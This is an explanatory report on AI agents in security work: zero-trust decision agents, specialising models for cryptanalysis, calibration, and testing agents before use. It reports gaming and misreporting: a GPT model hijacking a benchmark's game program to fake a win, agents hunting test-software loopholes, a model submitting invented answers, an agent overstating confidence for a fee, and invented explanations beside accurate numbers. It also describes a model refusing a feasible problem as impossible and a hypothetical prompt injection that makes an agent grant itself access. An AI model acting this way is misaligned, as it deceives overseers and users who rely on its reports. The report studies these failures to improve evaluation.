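*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as the decision point inside a zero-trust architecture, not as its designer. The researchers themselves laid out the five network zones, which represent a simulated military coalition. A lead agent receives each request and consults specialised agents. Three core agents check identity, certificates and threats, and if any of them refuses the request, the lead agent denies it. Otherwise, the lead agent may consult further agents and then average the trust scores, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

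The researchers compared the agents with an ordinary program that applies the same policies as if-then rules. They used 160 synthetic requests, half of which the system should have allowed.

| Measure | Agents | Ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95% | 100% |
| Wrongly allowed | 3 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Wrongly refused | 5 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Time per request, in single examples | 46 to 134 seconds | Under a millisecond |

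The counts in the paper's table add up to 78 and 82 requests instead of 80 and 80, but they match the reported percentages if two entries are swapped.

The rules had an advantage because the researchers gave the bad requests known faults, such as a failed login check or missing patches. Roy and colleagues argue that agents can also respond to new threats that no rule describes. That may be true, but they report no test of it.

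Speed was a serious problem on their hardware, which ran a single copy of the model Llama 3.1 without a graphics processor. Fifty simultaneous requests took 82 minutes. The design also requires the agents to recheck every open session every ten minutes. At the speed measured, they could recheck about six sessions in that time, with no time left for new requests. Faster hardware would reduce the delays but might not have stopped the agents from wrongly allowing three requests.

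The designer must also decide whether the averaging rule should let other agents outvote a warning about a device, which the accuracy figure doesn't settle. In one example, a drone asks to write to a classified network, where the average score, weighted by confidence, must be at least 0.85. Four agents each give it a trust score of 1, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. Suppose the agent that checks the drone's condition had instead given a score of 0 with a confidence of 0.4. The average would be 2.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.87, and the drone would still be allowed to write to the network.

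### Why the drafter shouldn't approve

Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can change the policy engine's rules may make unapproved changes or damaging mistakes, so the organisation should log and audit every change. They also warn that attackers may trick an automated administrator into granting access they couldn't obtain themselves, and that such a program may log in with a simple key where a person would need a second factor.

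In the shop, the agent might add a rule that lets it read every machine's settings at any time, to keep the inventory current. The reason is sensible, but the rule creates the same kind of standing access that the backup service had. If the agent approves its own rule, nobody else checks whether it needs to connect to the database. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a machine's description, which the agent reads while compiling the inventory. If the agent follows that instruction and adds a new rule, a separate approver could still reject it.

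A second agent gives less protection if it runs on the same model. Roy and colleagues divide the work among nine agents so that none can grant access alone, and claim that a compromised agent can at worst block access. But all nine use one model with different prompts, documents and tools, so the same misleading text could cause several of them to make mistakes. The lead agent also chooses which specialists to consult, applies the scoring rule and issues the access token, so an attacker who controlled it could probably gain access.

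The drafting agent is safer if someone else grants it temporary, read-only access and it submits its changes as a proposal. An analyser can then check the proposal against properties that the agent can't edit, much as ShannonProver's agents couldn't alter the theorem they had to prove. The owner of each resource decides on the exceptions, and a separate program installs the approved version. Even read-only access needs limits, because network diagrams and access policies would show an attacker which accounts are most worth stealing.

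## What does specialisation add to a general model?

The nine agents in Roy and colleagues' zero-trust network all ran on one general model and differed only in their prompts, documents and tools. The researchers didn't run the same model without these additions, so their test can't show what difference the additions made. To measure the effect of an addition, a tester has to run the same model with and without it and change nothing else.

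### How developers specialise a model

| Route | How it works |
|---|---|
| Role or instructions | The prompt tells the model to act as a cryptographer, or to check particular things |
| Retrieved documents | The harness searches a library for passages that resemble the task and adds the best ones to the prompt |
| Domain tools | The model writes commands for a program such as an SMT solver or SageMath, a mathematics package that can factor polynomials and search lattices |
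| Architecture | The harness, sometimes with several agents, decides who plans, when to run code and what to do after a failure |
| Fine-tuning | Developers train the model to reproduce example answers from the field |
| Reinforcement learning | The model writes its own answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Adding a prompt, library or harness leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can reuse these when a better model comes out.

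Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, but it does need a verifier that is hard to fool. Fluri and colleagues report that in an early version of CryptanalysisBench, a GPT model took over the program that ran the security game and made it report a false win, which the verifier accepted. If that had happened during training, the model would have been rewarded for cheating.

### Giving agents the published attack

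In the routine Java programming tests described earlier, an instruction to write secure code halved GPT-5.5's rate of faulty programs but barely changed Llama's, while retrieved passages helped both. *KryptoPilot* (2026) compares different kinds of background knowledge on nine hard capture-the-flag challenges, and suggests that short notes from earlier solutions help little and may even mislead the model. Such challenges often need the exact mathematics from the original research papers, and even that may not be enough. On one challenge, the model's reasoning was right in only one of three set-ups, and its code was still correct only 15% of the time.

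Fluri and colleagues repeated their Tier 1 test with the paper on the published attack in the agent's folder, so the agent didn't have to find the right document. Where no paper existed, they supplied the description from NIST's public comments.

| Model | Schemes broken without the attack (of 49) | Schemes broken with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 40 |
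| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 44 |

Opus 4.8 gained most because it had often chosen the wrong target. On the encryption scheme BIG QUAKE, for example, it had tried to solve the hard decoding problem on which the scheme rests. The paper pointed out that a publicly visible hash in the ciphertext makes it possible to recompute the hidden errors without decoding, which the model had missed. On Round2, Sonnet 5 had spent its time on an 801-dimensional lattice, and the paper directed it to a shortcut through the public parts of the ciphertext. In a few cases the agent copied the answer from the paper, as when Opus 4.8 took a finished collision for the hash function EnRUPT.

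Giving Sonnet 5 the paper made one result worse. Without it, the model forged signatures for the scheme pqsigrm within seconds, directly from the public verification equation. With the paper, it tried the published attack instead and didn't finish. That attack recovers the whole secret key, which takes about 4,000 queries and a lot of linear algebra, although a forgery would have been enough to win.

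These scores may overstate how much the papers helped, because in close to half of the successful cases the agent never opened the paper. Sonnet 5, for example, decided that the paper for the scheme Qameleon was a leaked solution and broke the scheme without it. Some of the extra successes may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. On the schemes that agents broke both with and without the paper, they were about 1.5 times as fast with it.

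Agents given the paper still failed at the hardest attacks. On SIKE and RLCE-KEM, they identified the right attack but couldn't implement it in time. Mythos 5 gained more from extra time than from the papers, breaking 47 schemes with sixteen hours and no papers. Fluri and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in Tier 1 is programming the attack rather than identifying it.

### Tools that a model can't use

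Better tools, which ought to help if programming is the obstacle, did not help in one small test. *Can Large Language Models reason?* (Taneva, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested Qwen3-32B, a model small enough to run on two graphics processors, on a few challenges from the AICrypto benchmark that people find easy. In one condition, the model had to answer in a single reply. In the other, it could run Python and SageMath, read and write files, and submit answers, with up to ten attempts of 20 turns each. It solved nothing in either condition, and different prompts and longer reasoning made no difference.

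One challenge was an English text in which a Greek letter replaced each Latin one. The model recognised a substitution cipher and mentioned frequency analysis, which matches the most common symbols to the most common letters in English. But it then tried to send the text to Google Translate, even though its container had no internet access, and kept trying until it ran out of turns.

Taneva describes the key as alphabetical, with α for a and β for b, but the ciphertext doesn't fit this. Its last word, μπζερσιθ, stands for "congrats", so μ is c and π is o. The solver therefore had to work out an arbitrary key. The model named frequency analysis, which was a sensible way to start, but never carried it out.

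Two scores of zero show that the tools were not enough for this model, but not whether they brought it any closer to succeeding. Many runs also failed because the model didn't write its commands in the format that the harness required, so no tool ran. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, could take in only 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, and the record of files, failed programs and error messages soon exceeded that.

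Stronger models can misuse tools too. The logs in *KryptoPilot* show models rewriting complicated algorithms from scratch when a tested version was available, and introducing small but fatal mistakes.

### Five architectures, one model

*Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?* (Voet, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, compared five agent architectures while keeping the model and tools fixed. GPT-5.2 attempted 74 AICrypto challenges once with each architecture, with up to 30 minutes and 30 turns per challenge.

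| Architecture | How the agent works | Challenges solved (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Reads the files, then writes and runs one script | 22 (29.7%) |
| ReAct | Alternates between reasoning, running a tool and reading the result | 26 (35.1%) |
| ADaPT | Splits the problem into parts if a direct attempt fails | 25 (33.8%) |
| ReWOO | Plans all its tool calls in advance | 23 (31.1%) |
| LATS | Drafts three plans and pursues the most promising | 23 (31.1%) |

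The best architecture, ReAct, solved four more challenges than the single pass, but this is weak evidence that it is better. In a paired comparison, only the challenges that exactly one of the two agents solved count. The single pass did better on classical ciphers, so it must have solved at least one challenge that ReAct missed. The split most favourable to ReAct is therefore five challenges to one. If the two architectures were equally good, a split at least that favourable to ReAct would still occur about 11% of the time (7 in 64).

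Voet found that the loop's gains came mainly from debugging simple code errors, not from new cryptographic ideas. Of the 33 code errors Voet lists for the single pass, 21 were slips such as a value of the wrong type or a call to a function that doesn't exist. An agent that reads the error message can fix such a slip, while the single pass gets no second try.

More elaborate planning took much more computation for little benefit. ADaPT used 93% more tokens than the single pass on the challenges it solved, and LATS ran out of time on 14 of the 74. A longer time limit might have helped LATS, which Voet had restricted to three plans to keep its resource use comparable. The comparison also leaves out part of what a harness adds, because even the single pass could explore the files and run a script. Similarly, ShannonProver's harness saved Claude Opus 5 about three hours on a proof that the model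 could also finish without it.

### Training on the field

In *CryptoQA*, Elfares, Reisert and colleagues (2025) built a collection of more than two million questions and answers about cryptography from academic sources. They tested 15 models for factual accuracy, mathematical reasoning, consistency and other abilities, and had experts review a range of answers to set a standard for comparison. The models did worst on questions that required formal reasoning or precise mathematics. According to the abstract, fine-tuning on the collection improves a model's performance on cryptographic tasks, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the gain.

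The significance of such a gain depends on where the answers come from. *Question and Answer Dataset Corpus for Cryptography* (Dietz, 2025) describes an earlier version of the collection, which had over a million question-and-answer pairs. The language model DeepSeek-V3 generated them from textbooks and papers, without human labelling. A model trained on such pairs also learns any mistakes DeepSeek-V3 made, and a test set from the same source will count those mistakes as correct. Dietz then tested DeepSeek-V3 itself on the collection, along with DeepSeek-R1.

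BLEU, one of the scores in that thesis, measures how many words and short phrases an answer shares with the reference. Suppose the reference is "The nonce must never repeat under the same key". The answer "The nonce must always repeat under the same key" matches eight of its nine words but would be disastrous advice. "Use a fresh nonce for every message" is correct but shares only one word. A model can therefore raise its BLEU score by learning how cryptographers write.

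The strongest case for specialist training in these two fields comes from work on access policies, where a nine-billion-parameter model fine-tuned by Zhou and colleagues beat GPT-6 Astra on the team's own test. There appears to be no public test that compares a model trained on cryptography with both a general model of the same size and a current frontier model.

Outside security, *Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language* reports a similar success. Q is a little-used language for working with financial data. The developers put Qwen-2.5 models through further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the largest beat Claude Opus 4 by nearly 30% on Q programming problems. Because they combined the three methods, the headline result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The training data of general models probably contains little Q or Cedar, so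 specialised training has more to add there than in textbook cryptography, which the data covers extensively.

### Knowledge or vocabulary?

A specialised agent may sound more expert without being right more often. *CESBench* (2026), a benchmark on securing the cryptography in small connected devices, distinguishes sounding expert from being right better than most tests do. Experts wrote its 380 questions, 67 of which require a model to give a verdict and justify it. A wrong verdict scores zero, and a right one earns marks only for its justification. The best score among 11 models was 98.6% on multiple choice and 58.8% on these judgement questions. Part of the gap comes from the stricter marking, since a lucky guess earns full marks on multiple choice but almost none on a judgement question. Users need the stricter marking, though, because an agent that gives the right verdict for a bad reason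 may well get the next case wrong.

**Paired tests** show whether a component changes an agent's results. *CIPHER* has 150 programming tasks, each with one wording that invites insecure code, one that is neutral and one that asks for security. Any consistent difference in results between the versions must come from the wording. A tester can do the same with a document or a tool by running every task several times with it and several times without it. The attack-paper experiment suggests that the tester should also record whether the agent opened the document, and should give the comparison group a document of similar length about a different scheme. Without that second document, an agent might do better merely because a file in its folder hinted that an attack exists.

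Altered problems show whether an agent is reasoning or reciting. Wang and colleagues rewrote every multiple-choice question in AICrypto, changed the numbers in calculations and shuffled the options. These changes catch an agent that has memorised answers, but not one that has memorised a method. A harder test changes a detail so that the usual answer is wrong. For example, the guarantee for the textbook scheme with the two-hop proof holds only up to about 2⁶⁴ messages because the random number *r* may repeat. If *r* is instead a counter that never repeats, the term *q*²/2¹²⁸ drops out of the bound, and that reason for stopping at 2⁶⁴ no longer applies. An agent that still recommends stopping there has memorised the limit without understanding the argument for it.

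**New problems** rule out recall, provided that the agent can't look up the answer. In CryptanalysisBench, no model rebuilt the central method of the AIMer paper, which appeared after the models' disclosed training cutoffs. By contrast, when Taneva gave Gemini 3 Pro the Greek cipher, it solved it at once by finding a published solution on the web. An agent that can search may be very useful, but its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a scheme that nobody has written about.

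### What specialisation can weaken

Instructions that keep an agent on task can also make it less likely to report failure. When time was nearly up, Taneva's harness sent the model a reminder to try its best approach and submit an answer. The model sometimes responded with an invented answer, such as `CTF{example flag}`, which the submission check rejected at once. In a security review, the same reminder might lead the model to invent a plausible vulnerability.

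The prompt in CryptanalysisBench is more forceful. Fluri and colleagues compare an agent that refuses the task to a chemistry student who refuses to titrate an acid. They also tell every agent that its scheme can be broken efficiently, even when the scheme is full-strength AES, for which nobody knows such an attack. This claim may be one reason agents looked for loopholes in the test software when they judged a scheme secure. The researchers used the same prompt in all their experiments, so they have no results without it for comparison.

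Fine-tuning could also change how the model behaves on other tasks, because it uses the same weights for them. If every training question has a definite answer, the model gets no practice in pointing out that a question can't be settled. If the training examples include attacks, the model may become more likely to help with real ones. These risks are plausible, but no one appears to have measured refusals or expressed doubt before and after training on cryptography or access policies.

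A developer could test this with little effort by asking the original and the tuned model the same questions, leaving a necessary fact out of some of them, and counting how often each model's answers mention that it is missing. The developer could also give both models a set of clearly harmful requests to see whether refusals had changed.

### General capability or specialisation?

In cryptanalysis, the choice of model has mattered more than anything added to it. Fluri and colleagues gave eight Claude models the same harness and instructions, and the number of Tier 1 schemes they broke ranged from 0 for Haiku 4.5 to 42 for Mythos 5. Successive versions of Opus broke 30, 34 and 36. Adding the published attack raised the count by between two and nine. More of the better models' successes also came from exploiting the design of a scheme, which is a better result than exploiting a bug in its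 program. The share was just over half for Sonnet 4.5 and about four-fifths for Mythos 5.

The Delft theses offer similar evidence. With a ReAct loop and SageMath, GPT-5.2 solved 26 of 74 challenges, and Qwen3-32B solved none of its much smaller set. The two sets differed, so the comparison is only rough. *CipherBank*, a set of 2,358 decryption problems, also found a large gap between ordinary chat models and models trained to reason at length.

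Specialisation has mattered more where the model lacks information it can't work out for itself, such as the syntax of a rare language, an organisation's own rules or a list of common mistakes to avoid. On a test of writing access policies in Cedar, fine-tuning raised a small model's share of correct policies from almost zero to more than 40%, a gain larger than the gap between the frontier models on the same test.

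Some of what looks like general capability in these comparisons may be specialisation by the developer before release. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish full accounts of their training data, and a new model may have had far more practice in mathematics, programming or security than the one before it.

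## What reveals an error when the agent is sure of it?

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the user still has to find the ones that remain. If the agent is sure of a wrong answer, the user needs something other than the agent to reveal the error.

### Findings, assurances and dismissals

An agent makes a false finding when it reports a flaw or an attack that doesn't exist, a false assurance when it declares a flawed scheme, program or policy secure, and a false dismissal when it wrongly says that something can't be done or isn't worth trying. A false finding gives people something to test, such as a script that fails when they rerun it. After a false assurance, another reviewer can still examine the same design. A false dismissal is harder to notice because it stops the work that would have disproved it.

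Before its work led to a faster attack on seven-round AES, Claude Mythos Preview wouldn't engage with the problem and wrongly claimed that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. In a message Anthropic quotes, it explained that a search had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". That may well have been true, since few ciphers have been studied as much, but it was no reason to stop. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. Claude then rewrote its harness to look for new ideas and found some for six rounds. After moving on to seven rounds, it wanted to switch to a different cipher, but the researcher refused. Claude had the central idea of the attack a few days later.

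In the HAWK project, two agents investigated the idea that led to the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, while the other found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages until they agreed. If only the first agent had looked at the idea, the project's notes would have recorded it as a dead end.

One mistake came to light because a person insisted and the other because a second agent happened to continue; no test exposed either. Insisting is risky, because an agent told repeatedly that an answer exists may invent one. Anthropic could accept that risk because its researchers checked the results afterwards. The company doesn't report how often it overruled an agent's dismissal and got nothing, so the two cases don't show how often an agent is wrong when it calls something impossible.

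### Calibration error and the Brier score

Many testers ask an agent to state a probability with each answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent as calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right.

The tester computes the expected calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and finding the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the agent's confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

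Suppose an agent gives verdicts on ten schemes:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 0.10 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 70% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0.30 | 2 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 1.65 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. The Brier score is (0.85 + 1.65) ÷ 10 = 0.25, the same as an agent would score by stating 50% every time. The single wrong answer at 90% confidence adds as much to the Brier score as 81 right answers at that confidence would.

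If the agent had given the same answers but stated 60% confidence for all of them, its calibration error would improve to 0 and its Brier score to 0.24, but the user couldn't tell from the stated confidences which answers to check first. The original confidences help with that, since the answers at 90% were right twice as often as those at 70%. A third measure, AUROC, captures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 17/24, or 0.71, for the original confidences and 0.5 for the constant 60%.

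A user with enough past answers could learn to read this agent's 90% as 80% and its 70% as 40%. That would reduce the calibration error to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that real agents' confidence can be used to rank their attempts but needs this kind of correction before it is treated as a probability.

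### Overconfidence on hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that when the test launched, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. The calibration error is a root-mean-square measure, so larger gaps between confidence and accuracy count for more. The launch figures also make models look worse than a random set of hard questions would, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had got wrong.

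An encyclopedia article on the test *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 45.9% accuracy and a 50% calibration error, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46%, and GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and 49%. A model with GPT-5 Pro's accuracy would have the same calibration error if it claimed about 80% confidence on every question. Some of the gap between confidence and accuracy may come from errors in the answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

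*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used questions without an answer key, which is closer to the position of an agent analysing a new cipher. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. An audit left 87 that were clear and had still been open.

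| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's confidence ratings implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Its calibration error was 0.513 and its Brier score 0.351, but its AUROC was 0.714, about the same as in the ten-answer example. Khaitan and colleagues found that it repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. On the problem it rated at 90%, it reduced the question to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove.

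This design favours overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it feels sure about will pick many that are harder than it thinks. The ranking result also rests on only nine successes, some of which used the same method. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models guessed authors' ages, and for five of them stated confidence was not a useful guide to accuracy. A user therefore can't assume that an agent's more confident answers are more likely to be right.

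Models can do much better on other questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words in well-known books and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and a random guesser who always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than the guesser. The two best models had calibration errors of 46% and 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, so good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee it on expert ones.

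### Overconfidence on security tasks

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models to write programs for 100 tasks that tend to produce vulnerabilities, then to estimate the chance that each program was secure. In a separate test, the models wrote patches for known vulnerabilities in real software projects. "False trust" is the share of all outputs that were insecure even though the model had stated at least 80% confidence that they were secure.

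| Model | Secure programs | Calibration error, programs | False trust, programs | False trust, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 33.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 17.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 38.3% | 73.9% |

Two of these models date from 2025 or earlier and all are weaker than current frontier models. The scoring for the programs also exaggerates the problem. The researchers told each model to assume its program passed the functional tests, but they counted any program that failed them as insecure. Elsewhere the paper reports lower false-trust rates for the programs, 9% to 17%, so the size of the jump from programs to patches is uncertain.

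In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how well other agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. They could see the remaining agents' results, which gave them a sound basis for comparison. An agent judging its own new proof has no similar basis. Nobody appears to have published calibration figures for agents that analyse cryptographic schemes or write access policies.

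Training can reduce an agent's overconfidence without making its confidence much more useful. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered an agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while its steps succeeded 5.7% of the time. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent's ranking of steps by confidence also improved, but less. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

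An agent may also overstate its chance of being right even when it has the correct figure. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tested this in a toy setting where the agent earned a fee when the user delegated a task to it. The researchers told the agent its true odds, and it still reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. A commercial agent could face a similar incentive if its developer rewards it for keeping users satisfied.

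### A reader who can't judge the work

Someone who can't judge a proof or a policy may accept any answer above a certain confidence. In Siddiq and colleagues' test of three models, a user with a threshold of 80% would have accepted an insecure patch in 70 to 83% of cases.

Work that looks neat can also be misleading. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict whether coding agents would succeed on 100 programming tasks. For one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, an agent put the chance of success at 45% before seeing a patch, because the programmer would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the finished patch, it raised its estimate to 82% and noted that the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. A non-expert who reads such a patch has even less information than the agent,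 which could explore the rest of the code.

Checking the parts one understands can also give false comfort. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. A reader who checked a few of the numbers would have found them correct and might have trusted the explanations too. Sánchez, who works for a company developing such audits, wants every claim to carry a "receipt" that names the evidence behind it. A manager could then check whether the cited clause of a NIST standard supports the agent's claim, but she still couldn't tell whether another clause mattered more.

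It is unclear how often people accept wrong answers from agents on cryptography or zero trust. No one appears to have given non-specialists a mix of right and wrong advice on either subject and recorded which advice they accepted.

### A second agent

Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, they both miss a flaw 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the rate is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each agent's miss rate. For ρ = 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, which means the second agent misses 55% of the flaws that the first one misses.

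Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for agents that review security designs. The nearest evidence is about multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across pairs from 71 models, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This rate is a different quantity from the correlation, so it can't replace the 0.5 in the formula.

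In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions, or about one in 60. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on about one in 33,000.

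*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that raw agreement between models depends partly on the question, because one wrong option may attract every model. A plausible but false lemma like KINDI's could mislead two reviewers in the same way, so their agreement should give a user little reassurance.

Asking the same model repeatedly isn't a reliable check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and its answer was wrong on 48% of those.

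Telling a reviewing agent to look for bugs can reduce its confidence in failed work. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 review finished patches. With ordinary instructions, reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, and with instructions to find bugs this fell to 45%. The models also predicted success or failure after exploring the existing code but before seeing an attempted solution. All three made the same prediction on 87% of these tasks, and only 13% of the shared predictions were right. When they reviewed finished patches with instructions to find bugs, they made the same prediction on 44%, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. This improvement can't be credited to the instructions alone, because the reviewers also had the patches to examine.

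For example, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix to a library catalogue an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave the new field out of its reply, and gave the fix a 25% chance. But some of the improvement came from general pessimism. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so looking for bugs didn't help it tell them apart. The more thorough reviews cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

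### An expert with a queue

An expert can settle many of the questions that confuse non-experts and other agents, but has limited time. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 designs, 5% of which are flawed. It catches 90% of the flawed ones and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Passed | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

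The agent is right about 90% of the 50 flawed designs and 90% of the 950 sound ones, so it flags 45 real flaws and raises 95 false alarms. The expert has to examine all 140 flags to find the real flaws. About two-thirds of the flags are false because sound designs are far more common than flawed ones. If only 1% of the 1,000 designs were flawed, 99 of the agent's 108 flags would be false.

The time an expert needs to check an alarm depends on the type of claim. If the alarm comes with a working attack, the expert can rerun the attack in minutes or hours. The AES attack took two people nearly a month. At that rate, 140 alarms would take about 23 person-years. Anthropic says that its cryptography researchers have spent the vast majority of their time in recent months verifying Claude's results. It predicts that checking will become a bottleneck in academic cryptography, as it already has for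 ordinary software bugs.

The expert could require a working attack with each alarm, which would remove most of the 95 false ones. This would also remove some of the 45 real flaws, because agents in CryptanalysisBench often identified a weakness but ran out of time to exploit it. Alternatively, the expert could start with the alarms in which the agent is most confident. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75% included four of the nine successes. Checking only those 17 would have saved a mathematician a great deal of work but missed the other five successes.

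A second screening agent would catch about two more flaws but add about 43 false alarms to the expert's queue. This assumes that it performs as well as the first, that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and that the expert examines every design that either agent flags.

The false assurances are the five flawed designs that the agent passed. They make up 0.6% of the 860 that passed, so the screening has reduced the risk considerably. But an expert who rechecked 50 of the 860 at random would have only about a 26% chance of finding any of the five.

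The 10% in this example is an assumption. Developers and researchers have published individual successes, but apparently no measured false-alarm rate for agents that review cryptographic designs. Olejnik and Naskrecki report that almost none of a model's proposed attacks survive an exact test, which suggests that the real rate could be much higher when nobody filters the proposals first.

### Human specialists make confident errors too

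Agents can be useful without being perfect, because the people they would assist also miss flaws. HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years before Claude found an attack on it. SIKE got further in NIST's process before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. KINDI's designers published a security proof that contained a false lemma.

These cases show that specialists overlook things, but they don't show how sure the specialists were. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the team had wanted to explore a completely new direction, and that HAWK had succeeded in getting people to test the idea seriously. Designers who enter a public competition invite others to attack their work, so nobody has to take their word that it is secure. When a company privately asks an agent whether its design is secure, no rival will try to refute the answer.

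Khaitan and colleagues remark that mathematicians also misjudge which problems they can solve, and sometimes spend years on one without success, but give no figures. ConfidenceBench had only one human volunteer, who answered general questions. Neither source measures how well cryptographers or security architects know their own limits.

A fair comparison would require specialists and agents to review the same designs, with the same documents and tools, and to state their confidence before learning the results. Neither group could be allowed to look up the flaws. The tester would need to count false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer could avoid every miss by flagging everything. Several specialists would have to take part, because their errors may overlap, as the models' errors do. Nobody can be certain that the supposedly sound designs are sound, so an expert would have to investigate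 any alarm an agent raised about one before the tester could count it as false.

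## How can an agent be tested before anyone relies on it?

Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of agents and specialists on security designs, so an organisation that wants to rely on an agent has to test it on the kind of work the organisation does. A payments company, for example, might want an agent to review any program that encrypts customer records before the program goes into use.

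### The task and the worst mistake

A test needs a task whose answers someone can mark. "Review our encryption" is too vague, but the company could ask the agent to read one program and its documentation, and decide whether someone who can see and change the stored files could read or alter a record. The company should also keep the agent's tools, documents and time limit the same across tests, since changing any of these could change the results.

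Next, the company decides which error would do the most harm. In this case, the worst error is approving a program that exposes records, while a false alarm only wastes some of a programmer's time. For an agent that writes access policies in a hospital, the worst error might be keeping a doctor from a patient's record in an emergency. The company should write down a pass mark before it sees any results, such as no missed flaws and at most 10% false alarms. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a mark the agent happened to meet.

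### Four kinds of case

| Kind of case | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | The program picks a random nonce when it starts and uses it for every record | Reject the program because of the nonce |
| Sound control | The same program picks a fresh random nonce for every record | Approve |
| Missing information | The program counts its nonces up from zero, and the documents don't state whether the key changes after a restart | Ask about the key |
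| No known answer | Will traffic protected by ML-KEM today still be secret in 2060? | Nobody knows |

Each flawed program and its control should differ in only one detail, so that an agent that rejects everything or approves any tidy program gets one of the two wrong. The last kind of case tests whether the agent will admit that a question is open, as the review group CIRG did about future attacks on ML-KEM.

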